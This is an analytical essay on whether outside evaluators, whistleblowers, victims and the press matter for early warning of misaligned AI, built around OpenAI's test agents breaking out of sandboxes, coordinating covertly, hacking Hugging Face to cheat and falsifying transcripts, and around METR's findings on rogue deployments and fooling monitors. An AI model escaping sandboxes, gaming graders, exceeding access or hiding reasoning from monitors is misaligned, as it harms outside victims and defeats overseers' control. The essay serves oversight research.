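# Loss of external evaluation and whistleblowing as an early warning for misaligned AI

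## The outside channels and the argument about losing them

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developers or operators did not intend. Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to make the monthly accounts balance. The assistant finds a gap of £300, invents a receipt for that amount, files it and reports that the accounts now balance. The manager did not ask for a forged receipt, and has no particular reason to look for one because the total looks right.

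More serious misaligned behaviour has so far appeared mostly in laboratories. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists behaviour that researchers have provoked in tests: models sabotaged tasks, blackmailed the people running them, lied about what they had done, or tried to disable their oversight. It also notes that a model that does this in a test designed to provoke it will not necessarily do so in ordinary use. Evidence of misalignment is most useful while people can still correct the system or switch it off, and "early warning" here means evidence that arrives during that time.

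A developer uses its own staff and tests to look for evidence that its AI is misaligned. Some evidence also reaches people outside the developer's control through the outside channels, which are government testers, independent evaluators, employees who speak out, victims of incidents, and the press. A small group of people in a company or state who used AI to take or keep power without the usual checks (a "ruling group") would have an obvious reason to shut these channels. People disagree about whether losing them would do much harm to early warning.

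### What each channel can see

Government testers mostly examine a model shortly before its release. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both do this, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they found safety issues that the developers then addressed before release. This is decent evidence that outsiders catch problems, but weaker evidence that the developers would have missed them, since the companies might have found the same problems themselves soon afterward. These testers also have limited time with the model and see it only under test, not at work inside the company.

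Third-party evaluators are organisations or researchers independent of the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes them from the developer's own testers and from contractors, and credits them with wider coverage, freedom from conflicts of interest, and speed when a problem surfaces after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) refers to thousands of people willing to test AI systems, far more than any company employs or contracts. But developers decide who gets access and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Many evaluators get "black-box" access, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers but cannot look inside it, which is too little for many rigorous audits. Researchers who test a model without permission risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

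Embedded evaluators work inside the developer and have some of the broadest access given to outsiders, close to an employee's. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. But they could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

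Employees see internal deployment, which nobody else does. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define this as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be released. A model used only internally has no public users to complain about it, and no outside testers unless the company invites them in. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that employees see the risks of AI first. They are writing in favour of a law to protect whistleblowers, but employees' greater access supports their point. Still, employees notice warning signs as insiders and become an outside channel only if they decide to talk.

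Victims see the damage to their own systems but may not know what caused it. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was in this position when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. Journalists rarely see a model misbehave firsthand, but they bring reports to a wider audience and give some protection to sources who don't want to be named.

### From a sign to a decision

A warning is useful only if five things happen in order: the system leaves a sign, someone notices it, someone understands it, the knowledge reaches a person with the power to act, and that person acts. If each step succeeded 90% of the time (an invented figure), only 59% of warnings would lead to action.

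The first step can fail because the system deliberately avoids leaving a sign. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models this as a game between an evaluator and an AI. The AI can comply, defect or pretend, where pretending means serving its own aims as far as it can with no risk of detection. For a misaligned AI, pretending yields more utility than complying and less than defecting. The evaluator observes the same thing whether the AI complies or pretends, so the decision to deploy it cannot depend on which it is doing. A misaligned AI in this game therefore always pretends or defects, and the evaluator cannot tell from good behaviour alone whether the system is misaligned.

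Whether a misaligned AI can safely pretend to be aligned depends on who is watching and what they can observe. A second evaluator adds little if they send the same prompts and read the same answers as the first, but they limit what the AI can hide if they can read its logs or notice odd traffic arriving at another company's servers.

An evaluator may also see harm without recognizing misalignment as the cause. The bookkeeper who finds the forged receipt, for example, may blame a clerk and miss the warning about the AI. Even a well-meant system makes mistakes, so a single bad act is weak evidence of misalignment.

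A case from November 2026 shows the later steps. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Researchers usually monitor a model through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The sources said that some of the most advanced internal models hid this reasoning altogether or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Insiders had therefore noticed the warning sign and formed a view of what it meant, though they disagreed about whether the problem was fixable. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

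Publication then brought the matter to legislators. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* records that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly, and that Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year. These statements are not yet action, and public criticism may influence companies faster. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies respond to such criticism partly because they fear losing staff who come to think badly of them. This is an advocate's judgement of the record, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers.

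The first three steps make up detection, in which someone notices a sign and understands it. Disclosure happens when that knowledge reaches people outside the organisation. Outsiders can supply either one without the other. In the November case, insiders did all the detecting and the press supplied the disclosure. A government tester who finds a fault and reports it privately to the developer supplies detection without disclosure. Arguments about the worth of outside channels go wrong when one side means detection and the other means disclosure.

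### The argument in three premises

The case that losing the channels would be grave rests on three claims, and it needs all of them.

The first premise is that early warnings depend on outside channels. Dependence here means how much less likely a warning is to be noticed and acted on if the channels disappear and all else stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives two reasons to expect substantial dependence. Developers cannot fully foresee the risks of what they build, and they judge those risks while also pursuing capability, speed and market position. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes further and calls self-evaluation "structurally incapable of ensuring safety", because of commercial incentives, testers' familiarity with their own product, and tests that happen at intervals while use is continuous. Some of its figures are less relevant to this premise. For example, it reports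 that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they run, but that figure describes ordinary businesses and is weak evidence about how a leading developer monitors its own models. The strongest objection to this premise is that insiders hold the logs and the unreleased models, so outsiders may mostly learn what insiders already know.

Second, a ruling group would close the outside channels. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a leader seizing power could remove many safeguards, though not all of them alone. But a group whose power depends on AI would be the first victim of a disloyal system, so it has a selfish reason to keep some honest inspectors.

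The third claim is that internal substitutes would not make up for the loss of outside channels. An internal substitute is a person, office or tool under the controllers' command that is meant to do an outside channel's work, such as a safety team or a second AI model that reads the first one's logs. It answers to the people whose decisions it might embarrass. But it may also see far more than any visitor, and a monitor that reads every log could well catch more than a small team of visiting evaluators.

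### How much detection would go: a worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that insiders catch 60% of warnings and outsiders, working independently, catch 50%. Insiders miss 40%, and outsiders miss half of those, so together they miss 20%. Without the outsiders, the share missed rises to 40%, because no one catches the 20% of warnings that only outsiders would have caught.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that outsiders catch problems independently of insiders. If outsiders see only what insiders show them, everything they catch is already among the insiders' 60%. The two groups together then miss 40%, the same as insiders alone, so losing the outsiders barely reduces detection. It may still reduce it slightly, because outsiders may understand something that insiders handed over without grasping it. The calculation can also understate the loss, because it assumes that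 insiders stay as careful as before. If they grow careless once nobody checks them, and catch only 40%, the misses rise to 60%, three times the original 20%.

| Assumption | Missed with outsiders | Missed without outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders work independently | 20% | 40% |
| Outsiders see only what insiders show them | 40% | 40% |
| Outsiders work independently, and insiders grow careless without them | 20% | 60% |

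Which row is closest to the truth depends on the channel. The terms of access bring evaluators closer to the middle row. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them and had sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish, although in its arrangement with METR Anthropic gave up any veto over findings and kept only a right to narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the aim of closing the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. If that gap closed completely, evaluators would know as much as insiders and would catch more only where they judged the same material differently, which people with no stake in the release date may well do. These terms don't affect victims, because no developer decides what they see on their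 own servers. The last row assumes that scrutiny keeps insiders careful, which is an argument from incentives, and the fall from 60% to 40% is a guess at the size of the effect.

The table also leaves out disclosure, which changes the middle row a good deal. Suppose outsiders still see only what insiders show them, and managers act on 90% of the warnings that outsiders know about but on just half of those known only to insiders. With outsiders present, managers act on 45 of the 50 warnings in every hundred that both groups know about and on 5 of the 10 that only insiders know about, for a total of 50. Without outsiders, they act on half of all 60, or 30. Removing outsiders therefore means that managers act on 20 fewer warnings in every hundred, even though outsiders detected nothing that insiders had missed.

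### Four questions for each case

Real incidents don't provide percentages, but we can ask who noticed the sign first, who made it known, what would have stayed hidden without outsiders, and whether a ruling group could have stopped the warning.

Researchers inside the companies noticed what the unreleased models of November 2026 were doing, and people who talked to a journalist made it known. It is harder to say whether a ruling group could have stopped the disclosure. Anthropic's alignment lead had already written publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, so the general worry was known. But the report that internal models were writing cover stories for their monitors might have stayed inside the companies, or come out later in the companies' own words. A ruling group could probably have stopped that report by dismissing or frightening the people who talked,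 and would have been more likely to succeed if it had already replaced them with AI systems.

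## Who noticed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Staff at Hugging Face found the intrusion, shut it down and published an account on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. People at OpenAI had seen agents misbehave in related ways three times before the attack. So although the dates alone seem to show that early warning depends on outsiders, the problem may have been that insiders had the evidence and did too little with it.

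| Date (2026) | Who noticed something | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | Unknown; the agents kept their access |
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Advised that the test could go on |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Repaired the affected software; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Cut the intruders off |
| 16 July | The public, through Hugging Face | |
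| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer | Asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool, then responders | Stopped the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | Connected the two incidents |

The agents were AI models that OpenAI had left to work in a computer environment, some of them for days. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that tests whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. It ran them in sandboxes, computing environments meant to have no open route to the internet. It had also turned off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with attacks, in order to measure their full ability. Two models took part. GPT-5.6 Sol is also sold to the public, while the other was a research model that OpenAI used only internally and had trained to be unusually persistent. The research model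 did most of the damage.

Some of the exercises appear to have no solution. In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Each agent had instructions to use only one specified flaw. Many agents stuck on a seemingly impossible exercise looked for a way to cheat. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to cheat, which makes the break-in a case of misalignment.

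### What people at OpenAI saw before the attack

The first signs appeared during training in May, when agents that lacked a file they needed began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. OpenAI had provided the store so that agents could install programs, but by 26 May some had also used it to reach the internet. Around then, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told. In early July, OpenAI says, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board or understand what it meant for agents to be communicating. Either the team's observation never reached them, or it reached them in a form they didn't recognise as a warning.

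The lost weeks may have made the later model worse. Drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of training for the persistent research model to 11 June, when it could still read what earlier models had left in the store. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from one of that model's training runs. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common throughout the run, but more serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply. If someone had acted on the May sighting, OpenAI might have fixed the leaky sandbox and also trained a different model.

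The response to the 27 June alert is harder to excuse. A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, where a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but the staff may have taken the port sweep as a sign that the test was working, since a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking.

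A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the store and took it down. The responders who investigated on 5 July found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and on 6 July OpenAI reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. The response to the security hole was quick and competent, but it didn't change the models or the impossible exercises. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By early the next day agents had reached the internet again, and by that evening they had a new message board.

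### The victim sees the harm and the developer holds the cause

Hugging Face screens its security records with a language model that tries to separate real signals from noise, and this system caught the intrusion. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then used AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, and then switched to an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) on their own machines. They also reported the incident to law enforcement.

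Hugging Face did not know whose AI had broken in. Its post said it could have been a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its restrictions, or an open-weight model that had none. Both explanations assume a human attacker using an AI tool. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, presented the break-in as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to hacking led by AI. This was an important warning about computer security but not yet about misalignment, because nobody outside OpenAI could see that the agents were trying to cheat on a test they had been given.

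On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, wrote to ask whether the breach had affected any OpenAI data. By then each company had part of the explanation. The agents' messages to one another were on OpenAI's servers, and the traces Hugging Face held included the address of OpenAI's package store, although Hugging Face may not yet have noticed it. The enquiry didn't lead the companies to combine this evidence, because OpenAI was asking as a possible victim.

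At midday UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving accounts and permissions. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. OpenAI maintains that it had no reason at that stage to link any of this to Hugging Face.

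The link emerged by accident on 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own break-in, which Willison calls his favourite detail. The warning was incomplete until then, because no single person could have known both what had happened and why. OpenAI went public the next day. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models".

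The public learned how late OpenAI had noticed the break-in from people familiar with the investigation who spoke to journalists, not from his statement. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), published on 25 July, reported that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained several inaccuracies, but the timeline OpenAI published in August confirms the sources' account of the delay.

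### What METR and Redwood Research added

On the same day as OpenAI's technical report, three outside researchers published their own study, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

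Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but went along with it because it would help their "peers". One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest. A tester who examined a single agent in isolation would have seen little of this, because much of it depended on agents finding one another.

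Wijk and colleagues also revised the account of the agents' motive. They agree with Hugging Face and OpenAI that the agents were cheating, but conclude that they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how an automatic scorer worked and how to fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any exercise. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and took it to mean that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly, though OpenAI wasn't running any such check. Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat by an agent that had inferred the solutions might be stored there. OpenAI likewise describes agents looking for solutions online.

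This motive is the more worrying one for early warning, because an agent that steals an answer leaves a record of the theft, whereas these agents were altering the record. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had falsified some entries to show a different command from the one that had run. Every case they found was a small and obvious trial. As far as they could tell, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not a human reader. But better forgeries would be harder to spot, and the investigators couldn't rule out having missed some.

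The two publications of 26 August are hard to reconcile on whether tampering affected the logs. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different set of logs, but neither side explains the discrepancy, and the investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out. The discrepancy needs explaining because internal monitors depend on accurate logs.

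### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July. It agreed to seven questions, including one it had requested about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They couldn't run the main research model, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems either, though they could ask for data. They could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. They took no fee and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

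The researchers needed that access because many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), far too much for them to read themselves. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also powered about 5% of the attackers. They report that the analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One gave a misleadingly mild account of an agent that had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description.

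The investigation was arguably not independent, because the company under investigation chose the period, supplied the evidence and could redact parts of the report. The researchers concede in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies. They had worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They admit that this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but readers can't tell which passages were softened as a result.

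In their defence, the researchers stand by their substantive conclusions and state at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. They also found OpenAI's staff forthcoming. Better evidence that they weren't just trying to please OpenAI is that they questioned the transcripts it gave them. OpenAI first supplied about 80, then some 200 more. The researchers told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions from these, and on their second visit they searched the collection for the agents that had written 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the researchers back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search, which raised the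 coverage to a little over 90%. The researchers learned only on that third visit that agents had successfully falsified their transcripts. Both return visits depended on OpenAI's willingness to offer them, and a less willing company could have stopped at 280 transcripts.

The scope of the outside review limited it more than the redactions did. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the way OpenAI had handled its own investigation. No outsider has therefore checked OpenAI's account of what its internal team saw in May, or of why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. A company has little reason to invent warnings that it missed, so the ones OpenAI admits to are probably real, but it could well have reason to leave others out.

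### The other incidents

Several more intrusions came to light in the following weeks. Fortune (2026) confirmed a Reuters report that Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, had also found OpenAI's agent in its systems. OpenAI's later technical report gave a narrower account, in which the agents had taken over an application run by one of Modal's customers, and Modal confirmed that its own platform was never compromised. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had used somebody's account at another company to store stolen material, but it refers to that company only as "Organization 1".

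OpenAI also found an earlier episode in its logs. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research had used six Hugging Face users' credentials, which were exposed on the internet, to create files and a small relay program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. It disclosed the episode to the public three months after it happened.

More came out after August, including incidents involving a German wiki, an Australian Medicare portal and US government websites. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI itself had disclosed the probing of US government sites, hours before it paused training of its latest models. By then, Hugging Face, Reuters and much of the industry had been pressing OpenAI for fuller disclosure for two months. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described these growing calls as early as 24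 July.

Hugging Face and Modal could report what agents had done on or through their machines without OpenAI's permission. But the May notes, the 27 June alert and the seizure of the package store all happened on OpenAI's own servers, so outsiders could learn of them only from OpenAI or someone who worked there.

### Whether outsiders were indispensable

OpenAI would have learned that its agents had been stealing from Hugging Face even if Hugging Face had never noticed the attack. OpenAI's monitoring tool would still have raised its alert on 19 July, and the responders would still have found Hugging Face's credentials the next day. However, OpenAI might have needed Hugging Face's help to learn how far the agents had got.

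That conclusion depends on luck, however. The agents set off the 19 July alert by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which according to OpenAI played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, there might have been no alert. Fortune (2026) concluded in early August that OpenAI apparently hadn't known of an outside hack until Hugging Face was involved. Hugging Face also ended the attack, because OpenAI didn't know about the intruders and so couldn't remove them. Many of the agents had stopped running on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, but others were still inside Hugging Face's systems the next day.

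The case for blaming the insiders is just as strong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes that case in its headline, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This may be right, but OpenAI tuned that system after learning exactly what to look for. An alert also doesn't guarantee that staff will act. On 27 June a tool alerted staff, who correctly identified what was going on and let it continue. Even stopping that run might not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to new runs that OpenAI launched after 7 July. Somebody would have had to ask why agents in separate sandboxes were writing to each other, and pause the tests until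 there was an answer.

Each reading is therefore right about part of the story. OpenAI's staff had enough evidence to prevent the attack, and they could tell that something was wrong without help from outsiders. But they weren't in the habit of treating odd behaviour by agents as a reason to stop. An outsider with the same access might have done so, having no test results to deliver, but no outsider was there in May or June, so we don't know whether it would have made a difference.

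Disclosure depended much more heavily on outsiders. To its credit, OpenAI announced its role within a day of discovering it. But by then Hugging Face had published its account, gone to law enforcement and found OpenAI's address in the evidence, so staying silent would have been dangerous. The first week of July is a fairer test of what OpenAI would have done unprompted, because agents had seized control of an internal system and no outside victim knew of it. OpenAI privately told JFrog about the flaw in its software, but the public didn't hear about the agents that had found the flaw until after the attack on Hugging Face.

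A ruling group in control of OpenAI could have effortlessly kept the May and June signs to itself, since nobody outside the company had seen them. Silencing Hugging Face would have been much harder, because it would have required power over a separate company and probably over the police and the press. But the group might not have needed to silence anyone. Hugging Face's first post described an attack by an unknown AI, most likely used by an unknown criminal, and the group could have said nothing and hoped that everyone would keep believing that. Its main worry would have been that Hugging Face's records contained the address of OpenAI's package store.

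## METR's inspection of internal models at four companies

In early 2026, METR tested the most capable internal models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and asked each company how it used and monitored them. No outside evaluator was watching a few months later, when OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in May. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the period from 16 February to 16 March and came out on 19 May. It is probably the best example so far of outsiders looking for misalignment inside AI companies before it harmed anyone. But it depended on the goodwill of the companies, any of which could have pulled out partway through without the public finding out.

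### How the exercise worked

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own tests and with public documents such as system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. It also drew on a separate exercise in which one of its researchers had worked inside Anthropic.

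METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft of it a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR's tests were unusually open-ended. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they included eight broad challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. More unusually, METR assessed whole companies, whereas earlier evaluators had mostly assessed single models just before release. Testing a model doesn't reveal whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it. No regulation was designed to measure what METR assessed. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an episode from a nonprofit that covers AI risk,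 adds that the transparency laws in California, New York and the EU apply only once a company starts selling a model.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to fix a bug, and the agent might secretly start a second copy of itself on the company's computers that keeps working after the engineer has gone home. METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed given the company's safeguards).

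METR found a mundane motive, which was to succeed at the assigned task. Developers train models to solve hard problems, but in practice they reward a model whenever it convinces the grader that it has solved one, even if it cheated. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. Opus acknowledged that the task called for GPT-3.5, noted that the scorer checked only the output, and found someone offering a free model online. An agent like this could start a rogue deployment because it needed more computing power to finish its work. On one programming task that METR had made very hard, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

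Agents also had the opportunity. They often inherit the permissions of the employee who runs them, which can include starting jobs on the company's cloud computers. The METR researcher inside Anthropic spent three weeks playing a hostile Claude and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming. The best models still had to reason in writing to do anything difficult, so METR judged that it would be very hard for them to disable or fool the monitors.

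The models were weakest on means because they were bad at covert work. They could take roughly as much computing power as their human user could access, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from a casual check. But some tried to hide messages from AI monitors by writing in Base64, a standard encoding that the monitors could read just as easily. The METR researcher also collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and the best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

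METR concluded that agents at the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The reassuring half of this conclusion applies only if the company investigates, and OpenAI let its test continue after the 27 June alert. OpenAI had taken part in METR's exercise, so by then it had its private report, and a public warning that agents routinely overstepped their limits on hard tasks had been out for more than a month. The contents of the private report aren't public.

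### Who found the incidents

METR also compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of 44 cases where agents took steps clearly against their user's intention. It leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour and gives the origin of each group of cases, which allows a rough count of how many each party detected.

| Where METR got the incident | Number | Who noticed it | Who made it public |
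|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of models that companies shared | 18 | METR | METR |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Companies that asked for anonymity | 2 | The companies | METR |

On this count, METR noticed 18 of the 44 incidents (41%) and the companies noticed 26. The companies' true figure may be a little lower, because a system card can include incidents that outside testers found. METR made 20 incidents public, and the companies had already published the other 24.

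These proportions are a poor guide to how much misbehaviour would go unnoticed without METR. METR found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, and listed only the most interesting after a quick review. If it had listed them all, its share would have risen from about two-fifths to about four-fifths. METR's 18 incidents also happened during its own tests, whereas it believes that most of the published ones happened in real use. So it mostly created new situations in which models cheated, and didn't find incidents that the companies had overlooked in their logs.

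Even without METR's tests, insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI would have known that their models cheated. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reported that the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for its predecessor. The companies generally reported much less cheating than METR did, mainly because METR set harder tasks. METR's tests therefore added useful evidence of how bad the problem gets when tasks are very hard.

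The catalogue provides stronger evidence that outsiders depend on what companies disclose. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 24 published incidents, and 13 of those concerned a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. None of the 24 came from Google or Meta. Anthropic's large share is more likely due to its publishing more than to its models behaving worse. What outsiders know about misbehaviour in real use therefore depends largely on Anthropic's disclosures, which it could stop making.

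METR graded each incident for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. It found elements of both in 25 of the 44 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if the companies had applied it. This is evidence that internal substitutes could provide much of the early warning that would be lost without external evaluation and whistleblowing.

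The catalogue is weaker evidence than it looks because it can contain only incidents that somebody caught. If an agent had successfully wiped its logs, its case would be missing. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or chose not to report. Within months, the METR and Redwood researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack found agents falsifying entries in their own transcripts. The grading also has a weakness, because METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to score each incident's severity, and Opus 4.7 was itself the model that misbehaved in at least seven of them.

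### What METR gave up to get access

METR openly describes the concessions it made. Any company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. All four named companies stayed to the end, but readers can't know whether a fifth dropped out. The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits this judgement was subjective. The report omits some supporting details without a note.

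METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, such as how hard to fight a redaction. It left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful editor would cut such claims about anyone, so these omissions are less serious than they sound. METR's decision to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies was probably more harmful. If one company's monitoring was much worse than the others', the public could not identify that company and put pressure on it.

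METR stands by its conclusions despite all this, and it got better terms than it was used to. Some later reviews had stricter terms. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the resulting post. Anthropic could veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was published in October. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could criticise its reasoning but couldn't check much of its evidence.

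### If a company's leaders turned hostile

All 44 incidents reached METR because a company cooperated. Eighteen depended on shared models, 24 on published documents, and two on information given in confidence. A company's leaders could end all three kinds of cooperation fairly easily. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* notes that no US federal framework requires companies to submit to independent assessment of these internal risks.

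METR could still buy access to any model the company sold to the public, and would probably find some of the same cheating. But it would lose the internal information that made its opportunity findings possible, and it would have no access to models the company kept for itself. METR would not learn of a rogue deployment inside the company unless an employee talked or the agents attacked somebody else.

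The company's withdrawal could serve as a warning. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are publicly known to have taken part in the first round, so people would ask why if one of them were missing from a second. The warning would be ambiguous, because a company might also withdraw over trade secrets or a bad experience with the first report. It would also work only if evaluators repeated the exercise on a fixed schedule and named the companies that refused. METR had only a tentative plan to repeat it, and refusals are harder to spot when companies withdraw silently.

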